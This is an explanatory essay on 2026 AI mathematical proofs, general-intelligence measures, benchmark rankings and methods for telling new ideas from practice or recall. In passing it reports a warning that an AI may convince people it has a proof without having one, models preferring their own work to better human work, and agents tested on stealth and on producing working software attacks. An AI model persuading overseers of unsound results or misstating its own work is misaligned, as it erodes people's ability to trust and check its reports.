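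This view seems too strict. Mathematicians have published hundreds of results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and Yates points out that the new proof confirms all of them, whether or not anyone understands it. Understanding can also come later. Number theorists made real progress in understanding the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks, and the nine-author companion paper reduced the unit distance argument to a few pages that a graduate student can follow. Bloom asked whether the unit distance result had taught mathematicians anything about geometry, and answered with a moderate yes. The proof brought no new geometric tools, but number theory evidently has more to offer geometry than anyone had suspected.

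Tao, one of the signatories, has proposed a change that is compatible with both sides' views. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, quoted by McBurnett, Tao argued that the field should reward people less for being first to prove something and more for digesting proofs, until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

The medallists' complaint is about the purpose of mathematics, and fully accepting it doesn't require doubting what the systems can do. How much people learn from a solution doesn't affect whether it was already on record or whether known methods would have produced it. But unreadable proofs make it harder to find out what kind of ability produced them. Experts could trace the unit distance construction to its sources because the whole argument fits in a few pages.

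### Problems with a known question and a checkable answer

The unit distance construction alone refutes the claim that AI systems cannot find new solutions, and a general-purpose model produced it without mathematical help. The weaker claim that AI only recombines known ideas fits some of the results, including the unit distance construction and the quasi-Riemann proof, but not all of them if Moshkovitz is right about unique games.

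In every case, however, people had posed the question long before. Riemann posed his in 1859, Erdős in 1946 and Khot in 2002. Each question was precise, and people had already established that it was worth answering. Finding a good question is a different achievement from answering one. Khot's conjecture shaped more than twenty years of research before anyone proved it, and proving it did not require a system to come up with such a conjecture.

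The models do generate smaller questions along the way. While working on the unit distance problem, OpenAI's model noted that points in the best arrangements might need enormous number systems, and raised the question of whether this was "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". That question led to the solution. Gowers expects AI to become good at asking interesting questions and building theories before long. He may well be right, but the 2026 proofs are only indirect evidence for this.

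These solutions are also only indirect evidence about fields where nobody can check an answer quickly. Experts or software could test each solution, so the failed attempts, including the 650 ideas that led nowhere in August, did little harm. There is no such test for a historian's explanation of a war or a plan for reforming a health system. Wood warned that even in mathematics, it will often be easier for an AI system to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. In fields without proofs, people may have to judge an answer only by how convincing it is.

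## General intelligence and uneven ability

People can check a proof or test a program more quickly than they can verify a research plan. They disagree about how much an AI system's success in mathematics and software shows about its ability to do work that is harder to check, such as planning research. They disagree partly because "general intelligence" can mean either how many kinds of things a system can do or how efficiently it learns.

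### Breadth and efficient learning

By the breadth definition, a system is more general if it does more kinds of tasks well. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) this way, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

Any measure of a model's breadth depends on a list of tasks, and people draw up different lists. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They left out government and real estate to focus on fields where the best models are most valuable. A benchmark that weighted industries by size would include both, and might rank the same models differently.

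The AI researcher François Chollet proposed the other definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, he argued, unless we know how the system acquired it. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and practice into skill at tasks that differ from what it practised. This is closer than breadth to general reasoning. In simplified form, his measure is the average over many tasks of

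$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

Skill is the level of performance the system reaches. The other quantities need more explanation:

- Generalisation difficulty is how little the practice cases give away about the test cases. It is zero if the simplest program that handles the practice cases also handles the test.
- Priors are the part of the solution that the system contained before it began to practise. If the shortest program for a task is 1,000 bits long and the system needs only 200 more bits to get there, its priors are 0.8.
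- Experience is the useful new information that the system receives during practice. Information that it has already absorbed doesn't count again, but information that it failed to absorb does, so slow learners accumulate more experience.

Noughts and crosses shows how practice can produce skill. The game has 5,478 possible positions, and a program that stores the best move for each one never loses. A bright child who has played twenty games may never lose either, although those games included at most 200 positions. The two players are equally skilled. But the program already has every position stored, so its generalisation difficulty is zero, and so is its intelligence by this measure. The child has to work out what to do in new positions, and so gets a positive score.

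A developer with unlimited practice problems can train a system until hardly any test question differs much from one it has seen. The system may then score as well as a far more efficient learner. Programming is especially susceptible to this because a computer can generate and mark practice problems almost without limit.

Many users, such as a company that wants working login pages, have no reason to care how much practice an AI system needed to acquire its skill. The amount of practice matters when someone uses that skill to predict how the system will handle a kind of problem its developers didn't prepare it for.

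Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Outsiders also don't know what the leading models were trained on, and people start with priors from evolution, which are hard to measure on the same scale as a model's training.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, together with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, the rule might be to fill all enclosed areas with yellow. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles draw only on basic concepts, such as counting and simple geometry, so that people and machines start with similar prior knowledge. Each puzzle has its own rule and the final test puzzles are secret, which makes practice less useful.

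Practice still helps, because developers can generate thousands of similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, responded with the harder ARC-AGI-2 and then with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. The player must work out the controls and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these scores, with a dash where it lists none:

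| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 97.5% | 90.0% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol trails Astra by only 1 point on the first test and 2.5 points on the second, which both use grid puzzles, but by 92 points on the third, which uses unfamiliar games. Skill at the puzzles was therefore a poor guide to skill at the games.

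Part of that gap comes from the test conditions. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the foundation recorded 62.7% for Astra with its standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own settings. According to MindStudio, a vendor of AI tools, the adapter lets the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next, as it would in OpenAI's products, whereas the older models ran under less favourable conditions. The fairer figure is therefore 62.7%, still twice Opus 5's score and eight times Sol's.

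Greg Kamradt of the foundation said that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence of efficient learning in Chollet's sense, and it refutes the claim that language models can't learn an unfamiliar game in a few moves. But the number of actions measures only the experience a system gains during the test, not any practice on similar games in training. MindStudio reports that the foundation cautioned against treating a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence and called the result a step change in interactive reasoning.

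### The case for one general ability

The best argument that software skill indicates general ability is the observation that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in subjects that seem to have little in common. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed a large table of benchmark scores and found one common factor behind much of the variation between models. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman had similarly found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed a general intelligence to explain the pattern.

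Epoch relies on this pattern when it combines many benchmarks into a single scale. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI estimates the probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly as

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If $a_j = 1$, a model with ability 2 answers a question of difficulty 0 with probability 0.88 and a question of difficulty 3 with probability 0.27. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same idea to benchmarks from many fields. If skill in software were unrelated to skill elsewhere, a single ability value per model would fit the scores on those benchmarks very badly.

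A shared ability is also plausible because an agent working on a large program has to read instructions closely, keep to a goal and notice its own mistakes, all of which help in other work.

However, this correlation between mathematics and software scores would appear even if learning one did nothing for the other. Newer models usually have more computing power and better training data behind them than older ones, and their developers worked on both fields at the same time. Comparing models of about the same age removes most of this effect.

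Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, raised a deeper problem in a reply to Spearman in 1916. Suppose there are 1,000 small skills, all independent of each other, and each test draws on 600 of them at random. Two tests then have about 360 skills in common, and the correlation between their scores is about

$$\frac{360}{600} = 0.6,$$

although there is no general ability at all. A common factor therefore shows that software scores carry information about other scores, but not that one ability produces them all.

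It may not matter for prediction which explanation is right. If the scores have always risen together, a good software score is a reason to expect a good score in another field. But this holds only for tasks similar to those in the index, most of which have checkable results. Epoch AI also uses its index to look for exceptions, as in its tests with the card game Earthborne Rangers. It compares how many of 21 objectives each model achieves with the score the index predicts. A model that beats its predicted score plays better than expected from its general ability.

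### Rankings that cross

In the formula above, a model with a higher $\theta$ has a better chance on every question. If models differ only in this single ability, any two of them should rank in the same order in every field, apart from chance, and anyone can check whether they do.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are an exception to this rule. Lee gives Astra 166 on Epoch's overall scale and Fable 5.1 164. Astra set the record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. The reversal is larger in OpenAI's figures. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, Astra scored 97.6% and Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

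On Epoch's scale, these differences are small compared with the progress between generations. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5, released about 14 months later, is at 150. At that rate, three points represent about two months of progress. The common factor therefore explains a lot about why 2026 models are better than 2024 models, but it is much less useful for choosing between two current models for a job.

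The choice of benchmarks affects the ranking too. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) agrees with Epoch that Fable 5.1 is better at software, scoring it 70 on its coding index and Astra 67. OpenAI's table puts Astra ahead on all five coding tests for which it lists both models, but gives no score for Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis coding index. On their general indexes, Epoch puts Astra two points above Fable 5.1, while Artificial Analysis puts it five points below.

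Astra's relative weakness in software is probably not just chance, because different testers found it again in a later version. In late November, Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on their benchmark but described it as bad at software engineering. Burnham's 2025 analysis had already found a second, smaller factor that distinguished Claude models, which were relatively good at working as agents and relatively weak at mathematics and images.

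### Tasks that call for judgement

All of these benchmarks have scoring rules that could be written down in advance. METR has also tried tasks where success depends on judgement, and the results are considerably weaker than in software.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes two tasks of this kind, which Newsroom America summarises. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

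The article also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models were clearly below it a year earlier. It doesn't explain how this fits with the finding that no design was useful. Perhaps a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being good enough to adopt. The improvement within a year suggests that the weakness isn't permanent. The standard is also demanding, because METR's staff are professional evaluation designers, and most skilled programmers would probably not meet it.

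A model's ability to judge arguments is easier to measure when people have already rated the same arguments, because the model can be scored on how closely its ratings match theirs. METR (2026) used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September. This dataset is probably the source of the philosophical task. But philosophers often disagree about whether an argument is good, so a model that disagrees with the human ratings isn't necessarily wrong.

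METR had seen similar weaknesses earlier in the year. Claude Mythos 5 solved software tasks that had been too hard for every public model METR had evaluated before. But on an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. It also occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks.

In its June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents could rebuild programs, a task that would take people weeks, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. The evidence included eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight.

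### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has the most detailed comparison of AI with ordinary professional work, because it used its own staff's work. In February, the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand parts of his job to AI, and it failed every task. Hong and colleagues then turned the attempt into a regular test with five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Each task has a rubric listing what Epoch would expect from an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely leave the task to the model.

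In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this score doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. The models could suggest promising research directions, for instance, but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. In its pilot experiment, Astra mistook an effect of its own faulty setup for a finding. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite receiving many samples of Epoch's graphic style, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one.

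Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. But Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

Hong repeated the exercise in November with six models and graded their work by hand. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index. This 17-point gap is stronger evidence of uneven ability than the three-point gap in software, because it comes from real work rather than another benchmark.

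An average of 82% is also compatible with few finished tasks. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability 0.82, it meets all ten with probability

$$0.82^{10} \approx 0.14.$$

The failures in November were mostly in research judgement. Models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. The best result was in analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor but not of an employee.

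These tests come from one small organisation, Epoch, whose staff wrote the rubrics and know its preferences. A capable researcher from elsewhere might also fall short of Epoch's standard in the first week. The results are good evidence of what Epoch can delegate today, but they don't show how the models compare with people in general.

### Ability profiles

Mowshowitz reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI and work, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". If ability is uneven in this way, separate scores for different abilities should predict success better than a single score.

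*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, develops this idea. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the method uses 18 dimensions, including attention, reasoning and how unusual a task is. The researchers rate how demanding each task is on every dimension, then run a model on many rated tasks and observe how its success falls as the demands rise. The model's ability on a dimension is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, much as METR's time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time.

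Suppose a model can handle tasks up to level 4 in reasoning but only level 2 in unusualness (the numbers are invented). A hard textbook problem might be level 4 in reasoning and level 1 in unusualness, and an odd puzzle might be level 2 in reasoning and level 4 in unusualness. A single difficulty score could rate the two tasks about the same. With separate scores, we can predict that the model will probably fail the puzzle because it is too unusual, even though it requires less reasoning.

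The study found that such profiles accurately predict success on tasks that are new to the model, and that many benchmarks don't measure what their makers intended because they also test other abilities. The researchers think this helps explain the long argument about whether AI can reason. Some tests of "reasoning" require only basic problem-solving, while others require advanced logic and deep knowledge of a field, so people who rely on different tests reach opposite conclusions.

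This seems to explain much of the argument, although the proofs of 2026 show that the level at which reasoning fails has risen quickly. Profiles are probably less useful for open problems, because rating how much reasoning a problem demands requires a fair idea of what a solution involves. Before May 2026, a rater would have had little basis for deciding whether the unit distance problem needed a new theory or an unexpected use of an old one.

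### Proofs and failed office work

AI systems can prove famous conjectures and still fail to plan a usable experiment. The comparison is partly unfair, because several of the most famous proofs came from internal models, in some cases with thousands of agents, while Epoch tested public models. Famous proofs are also the best results from a very large number of attempts, whereas Epoch reports averages. But these differences can't fully explain the gap, because Fable 5.2 solved open problems in physics and also fell short of Epoch's standard. Nobody has isolated the cause, so the explanations that follow are hypotheses.

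One explanation for models' uneven ability is that they have practised mathematics and programming far more than other tasks, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be checked. In April, Epoch AI found that progress on its general index, METR's time horizon and mathematics became two to three times as fast when reasoning models arrived. Progress on a fourth measure, WeirdML, did not speed up. WeirdML also consists of coding tasks that a computer can mark, but models get only five submissions and no outside tools, a setting that developers hadn't focused on. This suggests that models improve by practising similar tasks, and that a task being checkable only makes that practice possible. The evidence is thin, since Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models arrived.

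Fable 5.2's gains over Opus 5.5 fit the same hypothesis. According to Mowshowitz, they were large on some benchmarks and minimal on others, and Opus 5.5 kept its lead on two tests where a judge evaluates the finished work. If the hypothesis is correct, the models' weak judgement could improve quickly once developers find an effective way to reward good judgement.

Another hypothesis is that the unevenness may come from how people use the systems rather than how they train them. With a proof checker, people can run hundreds of attempts and keep one that works, so a model can succeed even if each attempt has only a small chance. Without a checker, somebody has to choose one of the attempts, and a random choice is no more likely to be right than a single attempt. A model that prefers its own work to better work by people is unlikely to choose well. Epoch's finding that models relied on first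 attempts also fits this hypothesis, although it doesn't show whether they would have recognised a better attempt if they had made one.

The models may also lack knowledge that nobody has written down. A mathematical conjecture contains everything needed to judge an answer, but Epoch's standard for a good chart is partly unwritten, and its designers learned it from years of comments on their drafts. On this view, the models could reason well enough and still fail, as a talented new employee might. The contractor-level result in the data centre analysis offers some support, because it suggests that outsiders also fall short of Epoch's standard. But unfamiliarity with house style can hardly explain why Astra mistook its own faulty setup for a discovery, since nothing about that mistake was specific to Epoch.

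## Tests that separate labour, familiarity and new ideas

An AI system might fail a task because the task has too many steps, because the system has had too little practice with similar tasks, or because it lacks an idea the task requires. Each cause would lead to failure in different conditions, so an evaluator can test for them by changing one condition and keeping everything else the same. An evaluator can also choose problems that rule out one explanation. For example, a system can't have memorised a solution that nobody had found.

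### Varying familiarity and length separately

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator gives an agent the manual for a new programming language and asks it to write the same algorithm in that language and in Python. The new language is as convenient as Python, so programs in it are no longer than Python programs. One version of the task has 10 steps and the other has 100 steps of the same kind. The scores in this table are invented.

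| | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 95% | 60% |
| New language | 85% | 20% |

The new language costs the agent 10 points on the short task, and the extra length costs it 35 points in Python. Together they cost 75 points, far more than 10 plus 35. It would be easy to conclude that long work in an unfamiliar language requires some further ability that the agent lacks. But the formula $p^n$ explains the whole table. If the chance of a mistake at each step stays the same, a task ten times as long has a success rate equal to the short task's rate to the tenth power:

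$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60, \qquad 0.85^{10} \approx 0.20.$$

The agent makes a mistake at about 0.5% of steps in Python and 1.6% in the new language, so unfamiliarity roughly triples the error rate. Longer tasks lead to more mistakes only because they have more steps.

Scores of 30% and 28% in the new language would instead mean that the agent either learns the language or fails to, and that program length hardly matters after that. Scores of 85% and 2% would mean that mistakes become more frequent as the program grows, perhaps because the agent loses track of rules it hasn't practised. Even perfect scores throughout the table would give no evidence about whether the agent can produce new ideas, because every cell uses the same known algorithm.

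Real experiments seldom vary only one factor. EsoLang-Bench made the language less familiar and the programs longer at the same time. Sharma and Chopra cite two studies that isolate one factor better. In one, models had to recognise whether a mathematical function was convex, meaning roughly that its graph curves upwards, as researchers nested the expressions more deeply. The leading models' scores fell from about 1.0 at depth 2 to about 0.2 at depth 100. In the other, researchers changed only the order of the answers in MMLU's multiple-choice questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 13%. The questions still required the same knowledge and amount of work, so some of the original score must have come from superficial patterns.

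An agent can also undo the evaluator's change by writing a translator from Python, as GPT-5.4 did for Brainfuck, so that most of the work is in a familiar language again. The evaluator then has to decide whether to ban such tools, and should report results with and without the ban.

### Supplying the key idea

The hint test from the chessboard puzzle also works for AI systems. If a system still fails after someone tells it the key idea, the obstacle is more likely to be in carrying the idea out.

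Hints differ in how much of the solution they reveal. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) uses five levels of hint to help train models on hard problems. The lowest level is feedback on the failed attempt, written without seeing the correct solution. The higher levels are, in order, a comparison of the main concepts with those in the solution, a general strategy, detailed guidance and a paraphrase of the whole solution. An evaluator could measure what a system is missing by recording the lowest level at which it succeeds. A system that succeeds only with the paraphrase has shown little more than an ability to copy.

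Hints can make a large difference, depending on their source. In *HintMR* (2026), a small mathematical model solved 4 of 29 problems alone and 12 with hints from a large language model. With hints from another small model, it solved 6 if that model had been trained to give hints and only 3 if it hadn't. The solver and the problems were the same throughout. An evaluator who had used only the untrained model's hints would have concluded that the solver wasn't failing for lack of ideas.

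*MathAdv* (2026) gives evidence of the opposite difficulty. Most of the models it tested could pick out the relevant knowledge and proof strategy in multiple-choice questions, but still struggled to write complete proofs in Lean. Given that knowledge as hints, two general-purpose DeepSeek models improved, but two versions of Goedel-Prover, a model that specialises in Lean proofs, did substantially worse. Knowing the right strategy is unlikely to have made the problems harder, so the advice in ordinary language probably disrupted a system that relies on patterns in formal proofs.

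A true but unhelpful hint can also make a model less accurate. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) gave models one or two theorems that were often useful for other problems, and the weaker models tended to become less accurate. On one problem, o3-mini started correctly but abandoned its approach to apply an irrelevant theorem about averages. A fair test therefore needs a control that gives the system an equally long hint that is true but irrelevant. If a system solves 20% of problems alone, 70% with the key idea and 15% with the irrelevant hint (invented numbers), the improvement came from the idea itself.

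Writing the hint requires a known solution, so the method can explain why a system failed on a solved problem, but it can't show whether the system can solve an unsolved one.

### Problems newer than the training data

A project called First Proof uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. The proofs have never been online, so a model can't have memorised them. Unlike open problems, these are also known to be solvable.

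In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems 24 hours to solve ten such problems without human input. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that organises the work of the same model, solved nine for $1,888, about 52 times as much. A system built on Kimi K3, whose weights are public, cost about $2,000 and solved none.

These scores can't come from recall of the finished proofs, but they could come from familiar methods, because each problem has a human solution of at most 12 pages and many research problems can be solved with standard techniques. Problems also stop being useful as tests after publication, so the organisers need a new set for every round.

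Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a much harder test that also depends on dates. Developers would train a model only on texts from before about 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The theory is well known today but wouldn't be in the training data.

The test has a good numerical check. By 1911 astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. General relativity gives the extra angle per orbit as

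$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a (1-e^2)},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the Sun's mass, $c$ the speed of light, $a$ half the long diameter of the orbit and $e$ a measure of how stretched it is. For Mercury this adds up to 43 seconds of arc per century. A model that derived the formula from its own principles would have done something extraordinary, and a student could check the number in a few minutes. A prompt that mentions curved space, however, would already supply much of the idea.

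The exact date matters too. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published an early version of the theory that included much of the necessary mathematics. A model that had read it would face an easier problem than Einstein did in 1911.

Researchers have begun to build models of this kind. A group at the University of Zurich trained Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models, on texts that end at fixed dates, the earliest being 1913. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford presented talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English texts from before 1931. They also showed it a few programs in Python, a language that appeared sixty years later, and asked it to write new ones. It managed only very simple programs and small changes to the examples. In one case it replaced a plus sign with a minus to turn a function that encodes a message into one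 that decodes it. This is a tiny achievement, but the model can't have memorised it from public code.

It is also a long way from general relativity. Much less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train the leading models, and a model trained on so little is weak at everything, so its failure would be weak evidence about the models of 2026. A success would be much stronger evidence, if no later text had got into the training data. A scanned book from 1905 may have a foreword from 1950, and a single misdated physics textbook could invalidate the experiment.

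### Open problems from a fixed list

Open problems are a stronger test, because nobody has a solution that could have leaked. A fixed list of them also supplies what Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls a "denominator", the total against which to count successes. People can learn from news reports which problems AI has solved, but not how many comparable ones it has failed to solve.

Epoch AI's benchmark *FrontierMath: Open Problems* had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. Working mathematicians proposed them, and an editorial board sorted them into four tiers. *About FrontierMath* says that a "Moderately Interesting" problem must be at least ten years old and at least two teams must have tried and failed to solve it, and that a "Breakthrough" would interest the typical mathematician in any field. Epoch gives each new leading model four attempts per problem and removes a problem from the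 list once someone solves it. It doesn't publish a percentage for each model.

Each problem comes with a program that checks proposed answers. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of $+1$s and $-1$s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can check all $668 \times 667 / 2 = 222{,}778$ pairs of rows almost instantly, but there are far too many possible grids to try them all.

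Most open problems require a proof rather than an object, so this format leaves out much of mathematics. Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept. One of the problems amounted to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, on which mathematicians had no firm consensus. In papers dated December 4, 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result is proved in Lean.

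The benchmark's history shows how hard it is to score new ideas fairly. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Barreto and Price, the two hobbyists mentioned earlier, obtained a solution to a problem that Will Brian and Paul Larson had posed in 2019. Brian planned to publish the solution. In July, Epoch removed the problem because it decided in hindsight that the problem wasn't notable enough. That decision may be right, but the hindsight bias described earlier could have influenced it.

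The number of problems counted as solved by AI depends partly on how Epoch credits joint work. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, Epoch provisionally counted the Hadamard matrix as solved by AI, although the announcement credited three people as well as Claude. A day earlier, it had counted a problem about a symmetry group called $M_{23}$ as solved by people, because one of the solvers said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. In September, it introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI.

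*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, avoids several of these difficulties. Bloom had criticised the use of his website's whole list as a benchmark because many of the problems were obscure and had straightforward solutions. He instead chose the 68 most difficult and interesting conjectures in advance. A system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, working alone, with one attempt, 72 hours and $300 per conjecture.

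A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. The whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, raised Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution.

Astra solved conjecture 74 in all six attempts and number 126 in all four. It solved three others in some attempts but not all. On another 56 conjectures, it failed in all 172 completed attempts. If every conjecture had been equally hard for Astra, its chance on each attempt would have been about 7%, and the probability of solving number 74 six times out of six would have been about one in seven million. So Astra's chance of success varies widely between hard open problems. It can reliably solve a few, and most seem to be far beyond its reach at this budget.

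A failure doesn't show that Astra lacked the idea, though, because it may have found a good argument and run out of money for the labour of translating it into Lean, particularly if the proof used standard results that Lean's library doesn't yet contain. Someone could investigate this with a solved conjecture such as number 74, by giving the four models that failed on it the central idea of Astra's solution and seeing whether they can finish the proof.

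### Searching the literature after a success

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted the post. Bloom's website lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

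GPT-5's literature search was useful, because an old result can be very hard to find when its author used different terms or mentioned it only in passing. But the announcement presented the search as original mathematics. The mistake came to light within days because Bloom knew what "open" meant on his own site.

Forgotten solutions are common enough that some can slip through even a careful search. When the DeepMind-led team went through 700 Erdős problems in January 2026, nine of its 13 successes were solutions that had already been published. If another project produced 13 apparent solutions with the same mix, a search that caught 90% of the old ones would remove about eight and leave about five, of which about one would still be old. The risk is much lower for a famous problem, since a published solution would be hard to overlook.

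A search should look for the ideas in a solution as well as the complete result. Drawing on a lecture by Tao, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range of cases, from a model reproducing a published solution to a model combining known results in a way that counts as real research. Experts can take a long time to decide where in this range a solution belongs.

The mathematician Roman Sauer was well placed to judge two of the results that OpenAI released on October 6, because both used one of Sauer's favourite tricks. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes the trick as replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. OpenAI's solutions used the trick and two papers that developed it on problems that were about as different as possible, and Sauer still called the solutions "deeply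 creative". The technique was already published, but apparently nobody had published a way to apply it to those problems. A person who didn't know Sauer's papers could easily have credited the model with inventing the technique as well as finding the new applications.

If a search finds nothing, how convincing that is depends on who searched. Specialists are the best choice, but they're also the most likely to remember work in their own field and overlook work in another.

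### Attempts, costs and human help

Even a result that is certainly new can mislead readers who don't know how people got it. Adamczewski and Bloom report several of Tao's complaints about the evidence on AI mathematics, including that companies announce successes but not failures, often omit the cost, and leave it unclear how much mathematicians guided the system.

OpenAI's October release is a good case because the company disclosed more than usual. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the accompanying files and found that the model had tried about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, or 9.3%. OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those the model tried. That is still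 remarkable for a few hours of computing per result, but it is a lower success rate than a list of 372 successes would suggest.

The disclosure was incomplete. Only ten results came with their prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning, and a summary written afterwards can leave out dead ends. Leech and colleagues also note that the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis didn't come from the standard procedure, so the average of three hours is probably a poor guide to how long the most famous result took. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* makes the broader complaint that the most impressive results come from inside AI companies, which reveal little about their experiments.

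Some mathematicians want companies to change how they test models as well as how they report results. After a survey that drew over 600 replies, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use, which would at least let outsiders repeat an attempt. OpenAI says it drew on this group's advice for its October release, although it used an internal model.

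Human help is harder to report than cost because it can come before anyone writes a prompt. METR quotes Anthropic's account of engineers without security training who asked Claude Mythos Preview to find serious software flaws overnight and had a working attack by morning. The prompt was essentially a request to find a vulnerability in a given program, and it contained no clever idea. But someone had still chosen the program, and a working attack is enough to prove that the flaw is real.

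Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes judging people's contributions to a paper by subtracting everything that standard AI tools could reproduce and crediting what remains, such as choosing the problem, reformulating it or creating a concept. An evaluator can judge an AI system by subtracting what people contributed instead. If people chose the problem, suggested that the conjecture was false and picked the best of fifty attempts, the system gets credit only for the rest. This works well when people kept a log, but it is much less reliable when they try to remember months later who first had an idea.

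Any such report should cover the choice of problem separately. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Litt, who writes that finding the statements of crucial lemmas "is often much more difficult than proving them". Benchmark problems come fully stated, so benchmark scores cannot measure that ability.

### Blind grading of novelty

Experts have to judge whether a solution contains a new idea, and people may judge the same proof differently if they know a machine wrote it. Blind grading hides that information. In its second round, First Proof sent each of 39 solutions to two or three referees from a pool of thirty experts. Referees and authors did not know each other's identities. The referees assessed novelty, explanation and citations as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions as a journal would.

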